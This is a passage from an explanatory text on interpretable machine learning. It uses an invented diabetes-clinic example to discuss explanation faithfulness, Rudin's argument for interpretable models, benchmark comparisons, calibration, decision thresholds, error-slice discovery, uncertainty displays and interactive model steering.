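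Shapley values depend on how the software fills in the features it hasn't fixed yet. It can draw their values from all patients, which creates impossible combinations, or only from patients who match on the fixed features, which avoids this. For a patient with both features, drawing from all patients gives the second model bars of 0.30 for blood sugar and 0 for body mass index. Matching gives bars of 0.15 each. It credits body mass index, which the model doesn't use, because knowing a patient's body mass index reveals their blood sugar.

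Accumulated local effects, another type of curve, reduce the problem for numerical features. The software changes each patient's recorded value only slightly and adds up the average changes in the prediction, so it rarely creates an implausible patient. Correlations between features still affect which method works best. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP and LIME on 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence when the features were independent, but better on real data with correlated features.

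### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves without further fitting, and checked how well the sum matched the model's predictions on held-out data. In the example, the partial dependence curves give the patient 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.65. The sum is off by 0.05 for all four combinations but captures 95% of the variance in the predictions. Selbæk and Hammer prove that no other sum of single-feature curves can do better when the features are independent, and that this result does not hold when they are correlated.

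An advantage of the test is that a picture doesn't score higher for being persuasive. But the test measures only what one can recover by adding up curves, and a good average score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right for a particular patient. Other measures have worse problems. When Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations to see which measures would detect the damage, one established measure failed on shuffled explanations, and two that reward simplicity gave the damaged versions better scores.

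People are not reliable judges of faithfulness either, because they usually compare an explanation with what they already believe. A doctor who sees blood sugar ranked as the most important factor will probably approve of the explanation, whether or not the model relies on blood sugar. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), which is sympathetic to these methods, cites a study in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

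An unfaithful explanation can mislead people, as a dispute over COMPAS shows. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear approximation could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never used it, much as the matching approach credited body mass index above. ProPublica's approximation therefore can't establish which features COMPAS uses, though this doesn't show that COMPAS treats people fairly.

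### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that people shouldn't use black-box models for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations added, if they can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can see directly how it makes predictions.

Rudin's central argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model that people can understand, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which one. The argument works well against surrogates, which are meant to imitate the model, but less well against summaries. The 0.40 in the partial dependence plot is exactly right as an average and becomes wrong only when a doctor applies it to one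 patient. Rudin partly allows for this by suggesting that people call such displays "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

She also argues that people usually give up little or no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model when the features are meaningful. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS is a black box mainly because its makers keep it secret. Its documentation suggests people could otherwise understand it.

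Complicated models create practical problems too. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge who can't see inside COMPAS may not realise that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not know how to adjust for that. An explanation adds a second model that can also go wrong.

Rudin considers two possible rules. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She accepts that good interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, but thinks a flawed model in a hospital or court would be worse.

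### Replies to Rudin

Hatherley and colleagues agree that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but deny that this makes them useless. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, and scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. A doctor, they argue, needs functional understanding, such as being able to predict how the output would change if the patient's data changed. They also cite experiments in which explanations helped people make better decisions.

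One weakness in the comparison with science is that a physicist who ignores air resistance knows roughly when it will matter, whereas a doctor looking at a SHAP chart usually can't tell where it is misleading. The reply is stronger when the explanation is used to find faults. The dip in the glucose plot revealed a real problem in the data, whether or not the rest of the plot was accurate. Rudin concedes something similar about a neural network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the machine and not the patient. She writes that either an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. An analyst can check such a suspicion against the data, which a doctor who has to act on one prediction often can't do.

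Interpretable models can also be hard to read. Krause and colleagues ask how anyone could interpret hundreds of classification rules, even though each rule is clear. A faithful account of one model also may not be the only reasonable account of the data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models of demand for shared bicycles that forecast about equally well but have noticeably different curves. The analyst can see exactly what each model does but can't tell from their accuracy which curves are closer to the truth.

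### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

The main interpretable competitor on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns like the clinic's records, is the generalised additive model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a version included in the software that *InterpretML* (2019) describes, builds the curves with modern tree methods and can add terms for selected pairs of features:

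$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The left side of the equation is the expected outcome, usually converted to log-odds when it is a probability. An analyst can plot every curve and show every pair as a heatmap, and together these plots describe the model completely. Some tools also let the analyst edit the curves. In the worked example, leaving out *g* for simplicity, every prediction from a model without pairs would be off by 0.05. Including the pair would make the model exact and show the interaction as a two-by-two grid.

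The broadest comparison is unfavourable to Rudin. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, picked 51 datasets out of 1,053 and set up a public leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the standings of 99 methods that autumn. A tuned EBM had 1,220 points, compared with 949 for a tuned linear model and 1,389 for CatBoost, a popular black-box method that combines many trees. CatBoost would beat the EBM on about seven datasets in ten. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957, enough to beat the EBM almost every time. It is a tabular foundation model, trained on a huge number of other tables, and can predict on a new one without separate training.

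Elo ratings show how often a method wins but not by how much. According to the same leaderboard, switching from the EBM to the best method for each dataset would reduce the error by 21% on average, while switching from CatBoost would reduce it by 17% and from Kumo-Tabular by 4%. For a yes/no outcome, the error is one minus the AUC, the ranking score that INFUSE's developers also used. If the clinic's EBM had an AUC of 0.900, reducing its error by 21% would raise the AUC to about 0.921. The EBM does worse at predicting numbers than categories. On the 13 datasets with a numerical outcome, it trails CatBoost by 392 Elo points.

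Other comparisons find little or no gap, at least against older black boxes. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), an EBM had the best average AUC over 40 datasets, at 0.919, with two boosted-tree methods at 0.917. But the EBM's lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the other 24, the averages for all three methods work out to 0.908 to 0.909.

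Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with newer models in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used ten methods to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. The EBM had an AUC of 0.843, and the best method, a foundation model called TabICL, had 0.844. The choice of features mattered far more, as removing two that probably resulted from heart disease (an earlier diagnosis and a chest scan) lowered the AUC of every method by about 0.05. This is the same problem as metformin in the clinic's records. The EBM also took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. However, even logistic regression had an AUC of 0.841, so the survey evidently contained few complicated patterns for a black box to use.

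This probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many features. If a drug is dangerous only for old patients with weak kidneys, the risk depends on the drug, age and kidney function together, and no combination of feature pairs can represent it exactly. Foundation models have also improved a lot since Rudin wrote. Her claim that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict still holds, but on many datasets today's best black boxes are clearly more accurate.

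There is also no reliable way to tell in advance which interpretable model to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, generally did best at predicting numbers. For yes/no outcomes, like the clinic's, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't help predict which method would do best.

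So the clinic would have to train several models on its own records and compare them, as Rudin's weaker rule would require. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. If a foundation model raises the AUC from 0.843 to 0.844, the clinic has little reason to accept a black box. If the AUC rises from 0.900 to 0.921, refusing the foundation model means ranking some patients less accurately, and the clinic has to weigh that against being able to see why a model predicts what it does.

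## Examining predictions, errors and uncertainty

An analyst can compare a model's predictions with what happened later without knowing how the model works. The clinic needs only the predicted risk and the outcome for each of its 250 held-out patients, so the same checks work for a three-group tree and a foundation model.

### What a confusion matrix hides

A confusion matrix counts cases by their predicted and actual class. To make one from predicted risks, the clinic must choose a threshold above which a risk counts as a prediction of diabetes. Suppose it chooses 0.5, and 30 of the 250 patients developed the disease (these figures are again invented).

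| | Predicted diabetes | Predicted no diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Developed diabetes | 9 | 21 |
| Did not develop diabetes | 6 | 214 |

The model is right for 223 patients, or 89%, but predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would be right for 88%. The matrix shows that the model finds only 9 of the 30 patients who became ill.

The confusion matrix doesn't show how close the model came to finding the 21 patients it missed. If their predicted risks were around 0.45, a slightly lower threshold would catch them. If they were around 0.02, the model has missed something about these patients and no sensible threshold will help. The matrix also doesn't show who they are. They could be a cross-section of the clinic's patients, or nearly all of them could be under 40.

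A confusion matrix becomes hard to read with many classes, since 100 classes need 10,000 cells. *Neo* (2021) still shows only counts in the cells, but it extends the matrix to hierarchical labels, so an analyst could look at all diabetes cases together before separating type 1 from type 2.

### Individual cases in Squares

*Squares*, by Ren, Amershi and colleagues, shows individual cases. Suppose the clinic's model sorts patients into healthy, prediabetic and diabetic. Squares gives each class a column and draws each patient as a small box, placed higher when the model gave that class a higher score. A solid box is a correct prediction, a striped box is a patient the model wrongly put in the class, and an empty box is a patient it wrongly left out.

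The analyst can still estimate the usual totals from the number of boxes, and can also see which errors were near misses. Striped boxes at the top of the diabetic column are patients the model misclassified with high confidence. These are worth checking first, because sometimes the patient's label is wrong.

In a controlled study, practitioners assessed performance faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix. This is better evidence than most such tools have, although the study tested how well people read the display, not whether they then built better models.

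### Editing cases in the What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that also lets users change the cases. The demonstration uses US census records and a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with capital gains of $3,411, the network's score was 0.336. When the user raised the gains to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

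The tool can also find the most similar person with the opposite prediction, which it calls a counterfactual. Here that person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains, even though raising the gains had just increased the score. A single-case curve explained this by showing that the network treated small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income, while zero, the value for 90% of people, had little effect either way.

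"Most similar" depends on how the tool measures distance. By default it adds up the differences between two cases *a* and *b* over all their features:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{j\ \text{numeric}}\frac{|a_j-b_j|}{s_j}+\sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} q_j\,\mathbf{1}[a_j\neq b_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and $q_j$ is the probability that two random cases share the same value. If ages at the clinic have a standard deviation of 12 years, a three-year difference adds 0.25. If half the patients are women, a difference in sex adds 0.5. If 10% smoke, two random patients match on smoking 82% of the time, so a difference adds 0.82. These weights have no medical basis, and another rule could pick a different patient. The counterfactual is a real record, whereas a user who edits values by hand can easily create a patient who couldn't exist.

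Wexler and colleagues report two bugs that people found with the tool. A researcher noticed that one feature's curve was flat for every case and found that a fault had kept the feature from reaching the deployed model. A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement and saw that one almost always gave higher values. Its code had swapped patients' first and last measurements. The developers are reporting their own successes, but the first bug had gone unnoticed for some time.

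### Reading a calibration curve

Sometimes people need the predicted probability, not just the predicted class. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of diabetes should develop the disease. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) shows two image classifiers, and the slightly more accurate one is much worse calibrated.

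To draw a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, the software sorts cases into bins by predicted probability. At the clinic, 40 patients had predicted risks between 0.2 and 0.3, averaging 0.25. If 6 of them (15%) developed diabetes, the software plots a point at 0.25 across and 0.15 up. Predicted and observed rates are equal along the diagonal. This point lies below it, so the model overstated the risk for these patients.

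The gap could still be due to chance. With 6 cases among 40 patients, a 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 7% to 29%, which includes 25%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) illustrates the method with 500 cases in ten bins, an average of 50 per bin. The margin of error for a bin of that size can reach 14 percentage points either way.

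Wider bins contain more cases but can hide local errors. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance that analysts need to settle for each problem. The binning method can also change how well calibrated a model looks. In an example from Xenopoulos and colleagues, a model looks well calibrated when the bins hold equal numbers of cases, but not when they have equal widths.

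Opposite errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 10 of the 40 patients had developed diabetes, as predicted. The point would lie on the diagonal even if 8 of them were among the 20 patients with a diabetic parent and 2 were among the other 20, which would mean real risks of 40% and 10%. To help reveal such errors, the Calibrate tool lets analysts select a range of a feature's values and see the curve for that subgroup. It also shows how many predictions lie at each level and adds a curve learned from the individual predictions, which is less sensitive to the choice of bins.

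Analysts often summarise the curve as the expected calibration error, the average gap between predictions and outcomes weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$ECE=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\,\bigr|$$

The bin with 6 cases among 40 patients contributes 40/250 × 0.10 = 0.016. A model with a low total isn't necessarily useful. If it gave every patient a risk of 12%, it would be perfectly calibrated at this clinic, but the doctor couldn't use it to identify who is likely to become ill. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that calibration is a property of a population and can't be used to decide which individual predictions to trust.

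### Choosing a decision threshold

Suppose the clinic offers a follow-up programme to patients above some predicted risk. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a patient who becomes ill, both compared with making the right decision. For a patient with risk *p*, offering the programme has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{FP}$, because it is a mistake only if the patient would have stayed healthy. Not offering it has an expected cost of $pC_{FN}$. The clinic should therefore act when

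$$(1-p)\,C_{FP}<p\,C_{FN},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The usual 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad. The table compares the options for the clinic's held-out patients, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 9.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed patients | Accuracy | Total cost |
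|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 30 | 88% | 270 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 6 | 21 | 89% | 195 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 74 | 4 | 69% | 110 |

The best rule is the least accurate of the three. It also sends 100 of the 250 patients to the programme, which the clinic may not have room for.

The formula assumes that the predictions are calibrated. Half of the patients in INFUSE's cohort are diabetic, so a model trained on it without adjustment would give a patient whose real risk is 3% a predicted risk of about 18%, well above the threshold. The model could still be excellent at ranking patients by risk.

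After the user enters the cost ratio, the What-If Tool instead searches for the threshold that works best on the loaded cases. This doesn't require calibration, but because the threshold is fitted to those cases, the clinic would need data from other patients to estimate how well it performs.

The tool can also set separate thresholds for different groups, for example so that the model classifies equal shares of men and women as high earners. In the census data, this meant raising the threshold for men and lowering it for women. If predictions are calibrated within each group, separate thresholds imply that missed cases and false alarms are weighted differently for each group. A clinic that used thresholds of 0.15 for men and 0.07 for women would be treating a missed case as equal to about 6 false alarms in men and about 13 in women. The clinic may have a good reason for this difference,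 but the tool can't provide it.

### Searching for subgroups with high error

A slice is a subset of cases with something in common. An analyst who suspects that the model does badly on a particular slice can filter for it and compare error rates. Slice discovery tools are meant to find slices where nobody suspected a problem.

In tabular data, a program can search for subgroups by testing combinations of feature values, such as "under 40 and has a diabetic parent". *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) makes this search interactive. Users can rank subgroups by error rate, by the share of all errors they cover, or by how simple their rules are. They can also remove a condition from a rule to see whether it matters. A map shows which subgroups overlap and which errors fall outside all of them. Divisi saves time by searching approximately, starting from a sample of cases. The search took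 about six seconds on a dataset of 75,000 language-model prompts with 5,000 features.

Thirteen data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicted airline passengers' satisfaction and was wrong 4.8% of the time. Eight noticed that the errors were more common among passengers outside the loyalty programme. Five wondered whether some of the patterns they saw were random or spurious. The tool couldn't show this directly, though it searches for subgroups in one part of the data and evaluates them on another.

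Twenty yes/no features give 9,920 possible rules with up to three conditions. Some of these rules will pick out groups with very high error rates even if the model's mistakes are random.

Images lack convenient features, so many algorithms group them by visual similarity and by whether the model got them wrong. A person then looks at each group and tries to say what its images have in common.

### Whether users identify the right failures

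In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the conclusions people draw from such groups are correct. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. As a baseline, they randomly selected images that the model had got wrong. Each method supplied 20 slices.

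Fifteen computer science students each examined 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images and described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. To test each of these hypotheses, the researchers gathered a new sample of images that fitted the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on this sample was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, as the others had fewer than 15 matching images.

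| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images fitting the user's description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Domino was significantly better than random errors, but the study was too small to show whether PlaneSpot was too. The three users who saw each slice often described it differently. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and all three gave different ones for 30%.

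Users' hypotheses were about as likely to be correct for coherent slices as for slices overall, although earlier researchers had often treated coherence as a sign of a good slice. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the user's description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' slices. A coherent slice can mislead because it may show only the model's errors. For example, a model might miss the giraffe in 30 of 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences. An algorithm looking for errors may return 20 of those 30, and the user, seeing only failures, concludes that the model can't detect giraffes behind fences, although it detects 85% of them.

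The obvious remedy is to check the hypothesis against all the cases it describes, including those the model got right. The students couldn't do this, and several asked to see more images. For this step, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that tries to find every example that fits a user's description. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users test their own hypotheses and also provides a list of slices, a map and detailed views of the images.

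### Later tests of error search

There is little evidence about people using the newer tools. The user study in *HiBug2* (2025) had four participants, who all preferred it to its predecessor on all four criteria. Their preferences are not evidence that the failures they identified were real. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, reviewed 52 papers on visualization for machine learning. They found that most aimed to improve a model or its data in concrete ways, but more often than not did not evaluate those improvements directly.

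Tests of the algorithms are more informative. For *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three experts define 21 kinds of failure in object detection, such as mistaking a dumpster for a truck. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to similar failures in image segmentation. The paper's method uses a language model to propose failures, then checks whether errors become more common as images fit the description better. On average, 73% of the top ten cases it returned for each known failure were examples of that failure. Three competing methods scored 63%, 31% and 28%. The last of these, FACTS, had scored 100% on an older benchmark with an artificially simple failure, so results on such benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on realistic failures.

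Even this test was easier than real use. Zhang and colleagues corrected every wrong prediction that didn't belong to one of the defined failures, so the methods never had to separate systematic errors from the miscellaneous ones that any real model also makes.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure for finding properties of cases that are associated with different error rates. For each property on a fixed list, JANUS measures the difference in error rates between cases with and without it. It then shuffles the properties among the cases to see how large a difference arises by chance, and checks the properties that exceed this level on held-out cases. In a test where a language model had to look up codes in tables, questions needing a long chain of lookups had a 65% error rate, against 7.5% for the rest. The gap was 67 percentage points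 in the half of the data used for discovery and 48 in the other half. Some shrinkage is expected, because picking the largest gap favours gaps that chance has exaggerated.

On samples from two public benchmarks, another search tool found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties on its list. The errors may still have followed a pattern that JANUS missed. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 cases, the procedure detected a real difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time, even when the property applied to half the cases. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The clinic's sample of 250 patients isn't much larger, so JANUS could easily miss a subgroup for which the model is seriously worse.

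### How displays of uncertainty affect decisions

A predicted risk already expresses uncertainty about a yes/no outcome, but a forecast of a quantity needs a range. Suppose a clinic expects 50 referrals next month, with a bell-shaped distribution and a 95% interval from 30 to 70, and has staff for 60. The interval doesn't directly show the probability of more than 60 referrals. Someone who assumes that all values inside it are equally likely would overestimate that probability, at about 26%.

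A quantile dotplot lets readers estimate a probability by counting dots. It divides the distribution into equally likely parts and draws a dot for each, so each of 20 dots represents a 5% chance. Three dots lie above 60, so the estimated chance of a value above 60 is 15%, close to the exact 16%. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several experiments in which people drew better inferences from quantile dotplots than from intervals, which are widely misread.

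A display that helps people make better estimates doesn't necessarily help them make better decisions. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared intervals, density curves, quantile dotplots and animations of random outcomes, each with and without a line marking the average. Adding the line slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, as if they were paying less attention to the uncertainty. But the displays that gave the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) also found that judgements and decisions can differ in accuracy. Its first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, people's decisions were more accurate than their judgements, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, though the effects were small.

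When predictions come from an actual model, showing uncertainty at all may matter more than the choice of chart. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make 40 predictions each about income, credit or students' grades. People who saw the model's prediction with its uncertainty made more accurate decisions than people who saw only the prediction. In a second experiment, performance was similar across different displays, including dotplots. However, the researchers used the true answers to make sure the uncertainty estimates were good. A clinic can't do that for a new patient, so a deployed model's estimates may not be good enough to give the same benefit.

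Good calibration may not be enough either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that people's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely only after a further correction based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. The correction changes the displayed probability so that people respond to it as they should to the true one. A doctor who took the corrected number literally, or put it into the threshold formula, would be misled.

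Experts may also dislike seeing uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts were significantly less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty in a staffing forecast. Adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly improve their confidence or trust. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since a forecast without a range can make people overconfident.

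### What past cases can't show

All these displays depend on which cases the clinic has. If its held-out data include ten patients under 25 and the model is right about all of them, the true error rate for that group could still be as high as 26% (at that rate, the model would get all ten right 5% of the time). If the data include no such patients, the matrix, calibration curve and subgroup search will look the same whether the model is perfect or useless for that group. Similarly, the first Google Flu Trends model passed its held-out test on data that did not yet include a spring pandemic. Zhang and colleagues warn that error search can't reveal failures that are too rare in the evaluation data.

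An analyst can use the What-If Tool to create a hypothetical 22-year-old patient and see what a diabetes model predicts. The analyst may notice that the prediction is implausible, but can't confirm that a plausible prediction is correct, because a hypothetical patient has no real outcome to check it against. An uncertainty interval doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the kinds of uncertainty that someone has quantified.

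The recorded outcomes also have gaps. If patients with diabetes have never been tested, the records count them as healthy, and the model's correct predictions for them look like false alarms. Once the clinic acts on the predictions, those for patients whose diabetes was prevented by the follow-up programme can also look like false alarms, so the model will appear worse the more effective the programme is.

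## Turning an analyst's actions into model changes

After an analyst finds a subgroup with too many errors, the software needs something it can calculate with to change the model, such as a corrected label, a feature weight, the penalty for a mistake or a new cut point. Analysts often have only a feeling that two patients are alike, or that one kind of mistake is too common. A steering interface has to convert this feeling into numbers, usually by making assumptions about what the analyst meant.

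### Four kinds of knowledge

Lu and colleagues sort human knowledge by how exact it is. Taxonomic knowledge, the most exact kind, lets a person assign a case to its class. For example, a specialist who recognises type 1 diabetes in the record of a thin thirty-year-old can correct a label of type 2. Relational knowledge is knowledge of which cases resemble each other. The specialist may be sure that two patients belong together without having a name for the group.

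Germane knowledge is a sense of what is relevant that comes from experience and is hard to put into words. It might lead the specialist to leave out a few odd records, or to look only at blood sugar readings within a certain range. Hazy knowledge is vaguer still. The specialist may feel only that the latest model is worse than the previous one, or that it misses more people than a clinic should tolerate.

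Relational knowledge is the most common kind in the systems Lu and colleagues surveyed. Analysts can also gain more exact knowledge as they work. In one of the survey's examples, an analyst groups people's names that seem alike, then realises that the groups correspond to nationalities and can label them. Lu and colleagues warn that the same interfaces let analysts put their biases into a model, and question the point of using technology to learn something new if analysts bend it to fit their existing beliefs.

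Analysts can adjust a model through controls such as sliders, but only if they understand the settings. A doctor who has never heard of principal components won't know which way to move a slider that weights them. Endert and colleagues describe an alternative called semantic interaction. The analyst works on the displayed cases, for example by moving two points closer together, and the software infers how the settings should change. Analysts need to know less about the model, but the software can infer a change they didn't intend. For example, moving a point only to read the label underneath it may change the model.

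### What people change in practice

Xing and colleagues examined papers on 184 systems and recorded the user actions each paper reported. In 60.3% of the papers, someone took a concrete action through the interface. In another 12.5%, people acted outside it, usually by writing code or changing settings elsewhere. Another 12.0% only suggested actions that users might take, and 15.2% reported none. Most of the papers that reported none described systems for explaining models.

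The survey also traced 118 workflows in which people steered a model during its development. Analysts adjusted hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the maximum depth of a tree, in 39 of them. They changed features in 28 workflows, selected samples in 25 and edited data in 20, and a workflow could include more than one of these. Larger changes were rarer. Across the whole survey, roughly 15 papers reported changes to a model's architecture, 12 a switch to another algorithm, and 10 a change to the objective that training optimises.

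Of the 118 workflows, 95 displayed results from model evaluation but only 33 displayed information from data preparation. Xing and colleagues conclude that the field helps people see the symptoms of a problem more than it helps them treat the causes. For example, if the clinic's model fails because one laboratory used the wrong units, changing the tree depth won't fix it.

They also call their survey "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning, which is too strong a claim. The counts show what developers built and what they reported people doing with it, but not whether the changed models were better than the old ones or than models nobody had adjusted.

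### Labelling uncertain texts

A label is the simplest input an analyst can give a model. Labelling thousands of cases takes a long time, so active learning uses the current model to find the cases whose labels would help most. These are usually the cases whose predictions are least certain.

*Visual Classifier Training for Text Document Retrieval* (Heimerl, Koch and colleagues, 2012) applied this idea to searching large document collections. Analysts who know their field often can't write a query that captures what they are looking for, and usually don't know how to set up a classifier either. In this system, they train one by labelling documents. According to Lu and colleagues, the display marks each unlabelled document by its distance from the classifier's decision boundary, and the analyst can inspect the documents near the boundary through a lens. The analyst then chooses which ones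 to add to the training data, whereas in ordinary active learning the program chooses.

Suppose the clinic wants to find referral letters that suggest diabetes. A logistic regression gives each letter a score *s* by adding a baseline *b* and a weight for each word the letter contains, and then converts the score into a probability:

$$s=b+\sum_k w_k x_k,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the letter contains word *k* and 0 otherwise. The baseline is −1, "thirst" has a weight of 1 and "knee" has a weight of 0. A letter that mentions both words scores 0, so its probability is 50% and it lies on the boundary. The analyst reads it and labels it "diabetes".

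One simple way to update the model is to change the weight of every word in the letter by the difference between the label (*y* = 1) and the prediction, multiplied by a step size η:

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k+\eta\,(y-p)\,x_k$$

With a step size of 1, "thirst" rises to 1.5 and "knee" to 0.5, while the baseline, which the program treats as a word found in every letter, rises to −0.5. The letter's probability is now 82%. But the probability for a letter that mentions only a knee problem also rises, from 27% to 50%, because the label didn't specify which word justified it. Other labelled letters would correct this if enough of them mentioned knees and had nothing to do with diabetes.

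The system by Heimerl and colleagues highlights the documents whose predicted class will change because of a new label. If it highlights a batch of letters about knee pain, the analyst can open one and label it "not diabetes".

An analyst who concentrates on the boundary can miss the model's most confident mistakes, which lie far from it. If no letter in the training data describes diabetes as "sugar trouble", the classifier may give such letters a probability of 3%, and the analyst will have no particular reason to open them. A display of the whole collection at least lets the analyst look beyond the boundary.

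Xing and colleagues found 36 systems with label-related interaction, of which 22 displayed neither the recorded label nor the model's prediction. Active learning appeared in only about 8 papers. They recommend always showing the prediction, but acknowledge that it may influence someone who is supposed to label independently. Hiding the prediction avoids this influence but can waste the person's effort on cases the model already gets right.

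### Dragging similar cases together

Many methods depend on a measure of how similar two cases are. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts a patient's risk of diabetes from the share of the most similar past patients who developed it. The prediction can therefore change a lot depending on how heavily the measure weights differences in age relative to differences in blood sugar. Doctors can often tell whether two patients are alike, though few could write down a suitable formula.

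Brown, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Dis-Function*, built a system that learns the formula from dragged points. It draws the cases as a scatterplot in which similar cases should lie close together. The distance between cases *i* and *j* is a weighted sum of squared differences over the features:

$$D_\theta(i,j)=\sum_k \theta_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2$$

All the weights $\theta_k$ start out equal. The analyst marks two sets of points, drags them closer together or further apart, and presses a button. For each pair with one point in each set, the software divides the new distance on the screen by the old one to get a ratio $U_{ij}$. Every other pair gets a ratio of 1, meaning that its distance should stay the same. The software then looks for the weights that minimise

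$$\sum_{i<j} L_{ij}\,\bigl[D_\theta(i,j)-U_{ij}\,D_{\text{old}}(i,j)\bigr]^2$$

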